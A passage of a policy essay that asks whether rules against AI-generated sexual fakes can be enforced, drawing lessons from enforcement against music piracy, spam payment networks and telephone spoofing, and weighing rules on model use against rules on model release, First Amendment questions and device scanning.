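C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites from n. If there are 20 sites and each user knows three, blocking one site leaves everybody with an alternative. Blocking ten cuts off only 10.5 per cent of users, and blocking 19 cuts off 85 per cent. These figures assume that users don't look for new sites.

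This approach also applies to nudification sites and to sites that share models, where regulators have mostly acted against a few at a time. But it stops working once a user has the model files, because one image model can produce new pictures indefinitely, whereas music listeners had to keep coming back for new songs.

### The part played by cheap legal music and film

In all of these cases, people deterred by enforcement had a legal alternative to buy. This was less true during the American lawsuits. In 2008 the record industry's international body still estimated 20 illegal downloads for every legal one, and record companies were only beginning to sell music without copy protection and to license streaming services.

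Legal supply also affects piracy, even without enforcement. When the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes at the end of 2007, piracy of them rose by about 11 per cent, according to a study by several of the economists who later examined Hadopi. Legal supply may also explain part of the difference between the British blocks. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block and was much better established by late 2013, so viewers who lost their pirate sites then had a better legal alternative.

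The studies cannot fully separate the effect of cheap legal music services from that of enforcement. Most plausibly, the services caused most of the shift away from piracy over the years, and enforcement sped up the shift when it made piracy inconvenient.

This applies poorly to sexual fakes, because no licensed service can sell a man a nude picture of a colleague who has not agreed to it. The nearest lawful substitutes are pornography made by consenting adults and generated images of people who do not exist. Some users might settle for those. Others want the picture because it shows her, so cheaper substitutes would not deter them.

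### Tracing spam to the bank

Spammers usually work on commission for an affiliate programme, a firm that supplies the online shop, takes the customer's money and arranges delivery. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this business from the email to the bank.

1. They gathered almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010.
2. Software visited a selection of the sites and grouped pages that looked alike. It picked out shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software.
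3. The researchers assigned the shops to 45 affiliate programmes.
4. They tried to buy something from the main programmes 120 times, using a different prepaid Visa card each time.
5. The company that issued the cards told them which bank had collected each payment on the seller's behalf.

Of the 120 purchases, 76 went through, and only 13 banks handled them. Three banks served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. That figure weights programmes by how much spam advertised them, and the researchers had no data on how much each one sold.

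They then considered which supplier a spammer would find hardest to replace. Although almost 40 per cent of the domains came from one Russian registrar, a new domain cost about a dollar and took minutes to get, whereas a new bank account took days or weeks. Banks also hold back part of a risky seller's revenue to cover possible refunds, and the seller may lose this money when an account closes.

Cost to the seller = price of replacement + daily revenue × days without service + money held back

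Suppose a seller has $10,000 a day in card sales. Losing a domain for an hour costs him about $420. If he loses his bank for two weeks and the bank keeps 10 per cent of his last 180 days' revenue, he loses $140,000 in sales and $180,000 in withheld revenue, a total of $320,000 before he pays for a new account.

### When the payments stopped

Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and owners of counterfeited brands began using the method themselves. They bought something from a shop and complained to the card network, which identified the bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes through two years of such complaints and placed 676 test orders, of which 429 succeeded. The table shows what happened to a programme after it stopped using one of its merchant accounts.

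| Next purchase from the same programme | Account had no complaint (185 accounts) | Account had a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, and on average they barely raised the share of cases in which the researchers could no longer buy anything. Pirated software was the exception. The researchers could make no later purchase in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, against 8 of 44 without one. With so few cases, chance could explain the gap, but the sellers' messages support the finding. One large software company had complained about every programme selling its products, and about every new account those programmes opened. In November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was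 closing until it found another. Soon afterwards somebody on a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programmes had closed.

Medicine sellers did better because their market was larger and complaints covered less of it. To keep investigators out, some telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of their identity card, which also drove away real buyers. Others disguised what they sold. In 2010 about 90 per cent of the researchers' medicine purchases carried the correct category code on the card network, but by mid-2012 close to 70 per cent carried a false one. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that complained. A few sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success.

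McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment firms that filtered out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. The method still works against sellers of counterfeits, but investigators have to keep using it.

Much of this applies to hosted nudification sites that sell subscriptions. An investigator can buy a subscription, find the bank that handles the payment and complain, even if the operator is anonymous and abroad. As with Civitai, this works only on a site that takes payments, so it doesn't work against a person who uses a free model on his own laptop. He may have bought a graphics card, but no bank could tell his purchase from those of millions of gamers.

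### Signing telephone calls

Telephone fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the victim's screen, so that a call from abroad seems to come from a neighbour or a bank. Since 2021 large American telephone companies have had to use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the company that starts a call signs a statement about the caller's number:

1. The caller's telephone company checks what it knows and chooses a level. A means that it knows the customer and his right to use the number. B means that it knows the customer but not whether he may use the number. C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.
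2. It writes down the two numbers, the time and the level, and signs this record with a secret key.
3. The record travels with the call.
4. The receiving company checks the signature against a public certificate and can warn its customer, or block the call, if something looks wrong.

The signature also helps investigators trace a call back to the company that let it into the network, as the telecoms regulator FCC (2026) notes.

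In August 2026, 47.5 per cent of calls arrived signed, including 33.8 per cent at level A, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The signed share was the highest the company had recorded, up from 37.8 per cent in April. Its data come from hundreds of telephone companies that use its software, so they are not a random sample of American calls.

One reason for the gap is old equipment. The signed record can travel only over internet-based (IP) networks, so it is lost if any part of the route uses older technology. As a made-up example, if a call crosses three stretches and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of preserving the signature, only 51 per cent (0.8³) of signed calls arrive with it. Large companies have mostly replaced such equipment. In 2025, 85 per cent of calls between them carried a signature, compared with 17.5 per cent of calls between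 smaller companies, according to the call-analysis firm TNS (2026).

Robocallers (people who send automated calls in bulk) have taken advantage of this. TNS (2025) found that they increasingly exploited the older networks of small companies, which is displacement within the telephone system. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that robocalls to Americans rose from about 50 billion in 2021 to about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and fraud might have grown faster without the signatures.

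A signed call can still be fraudulent, because a fraudster can rent real numbers from a careless telephone company. The volume of robocalls with valid signatures was mostly level in mid-2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). The FCC can respond by removing a company from a national register, after which other telephone companies must refuse its calls. It removed more than 1,200 companies in August 2025.

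That sanction is possible because every call has to enter the network through a telephone company, and the other companies can agree to refuse its calls. A picture made on a home computer can be uploaded to any website in the world that accepts it, without passing through a company that signs it first. The closest equivalent to the caller's telephone company is the platform where someone posts the picture. A government could require platforms to verify who owns each account, which would make people who post sexual fakes much easier to find. But everyone who posts anonymously for good reasons would lose the protection of anonymity.

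## Should a rule be judged by whether it can be enforced?

Music sharers, spammers and telephone fraudsters all depended on a network or a bank that other people could watch. Someone who runs an image model on his own laptop depends on neither, and sceptics can build an argument against rules on use from that fact:

1. Anyone can run a capable model privately.
2. Private use leaves nothing that the authorities can see.
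3. A rule does not change what people do if nobody can see them break it.
4. So rules on use fail, and the law has to bind the people who release models.

Each premise is true of some offenders and false of others. The conclusion also needs a further premise that the list leaves out.

### Which tools offenders use

How much the first premise matters depends on how many offenders actually use local models.

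The best evidence of local use comes from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and get it removed. They call open models the "tool of choice" for people who generate CSAM. On the dark web (sites that hide their users' addresses), they saw offenders warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, because a company might keep records and trace them. Some forums ban members who try such services. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts counted 202 models, including some that imitated identified victims.

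These are committed offenders who swap technical advice. The foundation does not estimate what share of all offenders they make up, and it can't see pictures that people keep to themselves.

Young people who make fakes of people they know seem to find their tools through social media and search engines. The American child-safety organisation Thorn (2025), in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 24 of them (2 per cent) admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Of those 24, 71 per cent had found their tools through social media and 53 per cent through a search engine. Because the group is so small, the true figure for social media could be anywhere from about 51 to 85 per cent. They named apps and ordinary picture editors such as Canva, but also DeepFaceLab, which runs on the user's own computer. Hosted tools are easy to find. Researchers searched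 for "nudify", "deepnude" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and every search returned a link leading to such a tool within the first 20 results, according to *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*.

Police cases point both ways. Anderegg allegedly used a model on his laptop, while Strahler's phone listed more than 100 web-based models. No published count seems to divide offenders by the type of tool they used, but a simple formula shows why the split matters:

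Share who stop when hosted tools refuse = h × (1 − s)

The share of would-be makers who rely on hosted tools is h, and s is the share of that group who would switch to a local model. Using invented values, 72 per cent of schoolchildren would stop if h were 0.9 and s were 0.2, compared with 0.5 per cent of dark-web forum members if h were 0.05 and s were 0.9. The first premise fits the forum members well and the schoolchildren badly, though s will rise as coding agents make local models easier to install.

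### What the authorities can see

The second premise mostly holds for making a picture but not for sharing one. Nobody noticed Anderegg's thousands of private images until he sent a few on Instagram. Korean police catch over a thousand deepfake suspects a year, many of them through chat rooms.

The police may never learn of a picture even if it is shared. Thorn asked young people who had not been targeted what they would do if someone made a deepfake nude of them, and 53 per cent said they would go to the police. Of the 82 who had been targeted, 21 per cent had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the cases victims know about are not reported to the police. Making reporting easier might raise the chance of punishment more than any new offence would.

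Police sometimes find private pictures by accident. British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds, according to a police statement in Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. Officers presumably search many of those suspects' devices, and some will hold pictures that nobody has reported.

The premise also assumes that the user is a person at home. A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers also uses it locally, but it has staff, customers and inspectors. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss duties for such users that include keeping logs of prompts and outputs and having a qualified person approve important decisions. A regulator can demand those logs whichever model the hospital runs. The sceptical argument is therefore much weaker against rules on hiring, lending and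 medical care than against rules on private image-making.

### Whether an unpoliced rule changes anything

The third premise assumes that people obey only because they fear being caught. Legal scholars also describe an expressive effect of law, in which a ban changes behaviour by showing people what others condemn. Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that this happens partly because a new ban is evidence of what the people around you think.

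Curl and Rozenshtein count this among the advantages of holding users liable, but offer no evidence that it works. Some evidence comes from Switzerland, where the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell when cantons stopped requiring people to vote, even though the fine for not voting had been too small to matter. But social pressure is weaker on someone generating a picture, because nobody sees them do it, whereas neighbours and officials can see who votes.

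Thorn's survey shows that many young Americans already think a broad ban exists. Of those surveyed, 73 per cent thought it was illegal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of an adult, which it isn't under federal law. About one in five mistakenly thought it was legal for a minor to make one of another minor.

The survey gives less reason to think that official condemnation persuades doubters. Thorn asked 194 people who did not think these pictures always cause harm what might change their minds. Only 18 per cent chose a police investigation, the least popular of the six options, while 40 per cent chose viewers believing that the picture was real. Similarly, most American children downloaded music even though they knew it was illegal.

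Still, the expressive effect would not have to be large to matter:

Share who stop = e + (1 − e) × d

Here e is the share of would-be makers who give up the idea because the law forbids it, and d is the share of the others who stop out of fear. With invented values of 0.05 for e and 0.01 for d, 5.95 per cent of would-be makers stop, about five-sixths of them because of the expressive effect. Nobody seems to have measured e for private image-making, so sceptics can't assume it is zero and defenders of the ban can't rely on it.

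### The missing premise

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if rules on release were easier to enforce than rules on use. That is doubtful for image generators. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed online after Runway deleted it, and a single developer abroad can supply anyone willing to look.

Some supporters of rules on use reply to sceptics that rules on capabilities are the unenforceable ones. In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people apply AI within their borders, but argues that no country can decide alone which capabilities exist. Each side therefore calls the other's rules unenforceable. Both are right about the hardest case, a still picture that someone makes at home with an old public model and never shows to anyone. Neither kind of rule can reliably stop that person, so enforceability can't settle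 the choice between them in that case.

### Four views on who should carry the duty

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues for rules on use on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, he argues, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. He adds that rules on development would burden small companies, and that a fraudster would be just as guilty without them. An earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), argued that regulating applications makes the people most responsible directly liable. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, adds that developers of the most advanced models can't manage every industry's risks alone.

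Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may have to share information. Those measures would help once there is a suspect. But the woman in a private fake, unlike the victim of a hammer attack, usually doesn't know she has been harmed, so she won't file a complaint however well prosecutors are trained. His argument is much stronger for fraud, discrimination and published fakes, where somebody notices the harm.

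In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful systems, for example those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They object to rules that apply above a set amount of training computation, as in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Such a rule would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. They also object that users can't detect whether a model acquired a tendency to deceive in training.

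Their proposal concerns the most serious risks from the most advanced systems, and they note that identity fraud and distributing CSAM are already crimes. It would still affect image models unevenly. Alibaba probably spends enough to be covered, so its small video model Wan would come from a regulated company, but a specialist such as Black Forest Labs probably would not be covered. They also argue that keeping a widely used system safe takes continuous monitoring, which a company can't do for copies on other people's computers. A company that publishes weights would therefore have to meet more of its duties before release.

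MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that limits on open models are worth having. He was writing about the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently leave out open models. People can strip the safeguards from an open model, he says, but that is no reason to release it without any. If a model failed its review, the government could order Hugging Face not to distribute it and cloud companies not to run it. He argues that gun bans have likewise improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns. He thinks the real gap is companies and servers abroad, and he would address it by co-operating with China and making compliance a condition of selling in the United States.

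How well a ban works depends on the size of the model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) criticises the push to control who may build and share models, which grew after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Most people who wanted to misuse a model that large would presumably need a cloud company, which MacCarthy's ban could reach, but misusing an image generator takes only one download. The comparison with guns is also flawed, because someone who gives away a model still has it. MacCarthy is probably right that a ban would deter ordinary users, and Civitai's ban on models of real people can't have achieved much more than that.

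Curl and Rozenshtein would choose the enforcement point according to the harm. They see more value in duties on those who supply the technology when something is harmful in any context, as CSAM is. If the harm depends on context, they would place the duty on people who can see that context. Whether a nude picture of an adult is harmful depends on her consent, which a developer can't know, so on their reasoning the duty would fall mainly on the user and the platform. Their approach is the most useful of the four because the answer can differ from one harm to another. But for fakes of adults, it puts the duty on the actors who are hardest to police when the picture stays private. They also warn that rules binding only established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous ones.

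Blocking a release altogether needs a separate justification. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for acting in advance only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. On that view, a takeover by a superintelligent AI qualifies, but criminals hacking with open models do not. Sexual fakes would not qualify either, since governments can respond after the first victims come forward. The weakness of this test is that governments can't recall the weights once they are released.

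### Licensing and the First Amendment

Opponents of release rules in the United States also have a constitutional argument. If a model's weights are speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, a government block on speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The opponents' closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

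Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. A contributor to the legal site Lawfare disagrees about language models, arguing that they are models of human expression and that limits on them should therefore have to pass strict scrutiny. He does not extend this argument to models of protein folding or the game of Go. Image generators learn from photographs and paintings, so they are arguably closer to language models.

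A related dispute concerns whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information and because companies make editorial choices when they train a model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may express an opinion that nobody at the company holds, so it is hard to call that opinion a message from one human to another. The article accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

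If Bartholdi is right, rules on use also have a constitutional problem, as Minnesota found when xAI challenged its nudification ban. But a legislature can limit a rule on use to speech the Constitution does not protect, such as fraud or, outside the home, obscenity. A licensing law is harder to limit in this way because it applies before anyone knows what a user will make.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building constitutional safeguards into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required censors to go to court promptly, prove that the film was not protected speech, and delay its release only briefly. For AI models, a regulator would have to finish testing by a short deadline and justify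 any refusal to a judge. That seems workable for the few models that might help someone build a weapon, but it would be much harder for the thousands of image models and add-on files that hobbyists upload.

### Problems with the test itself

Judging rules by whether the authorities can enforce them gives governments a reason to look inside private computers. In the mildest form of such inspection, a phone compares a picture with fingerprints of known abuse images before an encrypted app sends it. The Internet Watch Foundation recommends such checks and says they can preserve privacy. In 2021 Apple announced a similar check for photographs being uploaded to its online storage, with human review only after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that a government could make Apple add other pictures to the list of fingerprints, and the company abandoned the plan in 2022.

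A check before upload would not catch someone who makes forbidden pictures and keeps them private, because he uploads nothing and a new picture has no known fingerprint. To find him, software would have to classify every picture on every computer. Suppose it scanned 10 million computers, and 1,000 of their owners made forbidden pictures. If it caught 900 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would produce about 100,900 alerts, fewer than 1 per cent of them correct. Investigators would have to look through the private files of about 100,000 innocent people. A determined offender could still avoid detection by installing an operating system without the software.

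Defenders of the test can reply that it should also consider the harm enforcement would do. A rule should fail if the police could enforce it only by scanning every home computer. This works only if legislators decide which powers they will refuse to grant before they ask whether a rule is enforceable. Otherwise, each failure to catch people who break the rule becomes a reason to give the police another power.

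The test can also put duties on whoever is easiest to reach, even if someone else is to blame. Card companies made Civitai remove harmless fan art along with likenesses that people used for sexual fakes. Rules on use can have the same effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on discrimination by AI systems. Read literally, it might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

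*Responsibility follows control*, a post on the dri.es blog, replies that each rule should bind the person who controls a particular decision. It compares AI with drink-driving. The law punishes the driver, but a bar can also lose its licence, and in many states it is liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Nobody thinks the barman is as guilty as the driver. On this reasoning, Hugging Face should delete a model once it learns that someone made it to produce abuse images, but it should not be held responsible for every picture made with a general-purpose model. The penalty should depend on what the company failed to do, not on how much harm the user caused.

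The most serious problem is that the test may lead legislators to drop rules that victims need once the police have found an offender. Suppose a woman borrows her brother-in-law's laptop and finds nude fakes of herself that he has never shown to anyone. In England she can report a crime, but under US federal law she can't, because he has published nothing. The English offence gives the police grounds to seize the laptop, and a court that convicts him can take it away permanently. Even if the authorities punish only one offender in 46, as in the introduction's example, dropping the offence because the other 45 escape would not help his victims.

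Sceptics can answer with Fuller's worry that a rule falls on people arbitrarily when the police enforce it only by chance. Those people may often be children. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, written for lawyers who represent young people, warns that children may increasingly commit offences with nudification apps. In South Korea, teenagers already make up about 60 per cent of deepfake suspects. Prosecutors can deal with much of this problem by keeping most first offences by children out of court, which would leave the offence available for cases like the brother-in-law's.
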